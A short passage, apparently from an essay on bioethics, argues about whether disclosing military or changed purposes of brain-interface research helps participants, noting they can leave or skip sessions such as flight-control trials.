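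The most difficult objection is that disclosure may change nothing. Stanford's panelists saw that naming a danger wasn't enough to prevent it, and then approved the project. DARPA has openly announced military uses for brain interfaces and gone ahead with the research. Disclosure can't have much effect unless someone can withhold money, data or access, and a defense agency may not want to give an outsider that power.

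Volunteers already have some power over a change of purpose, because they can leave a study. If researchers had to explain the change before the next session, a patient who didn't want to help develop aircraft controls could skip the flight sessions and keep working with the robotic arm.
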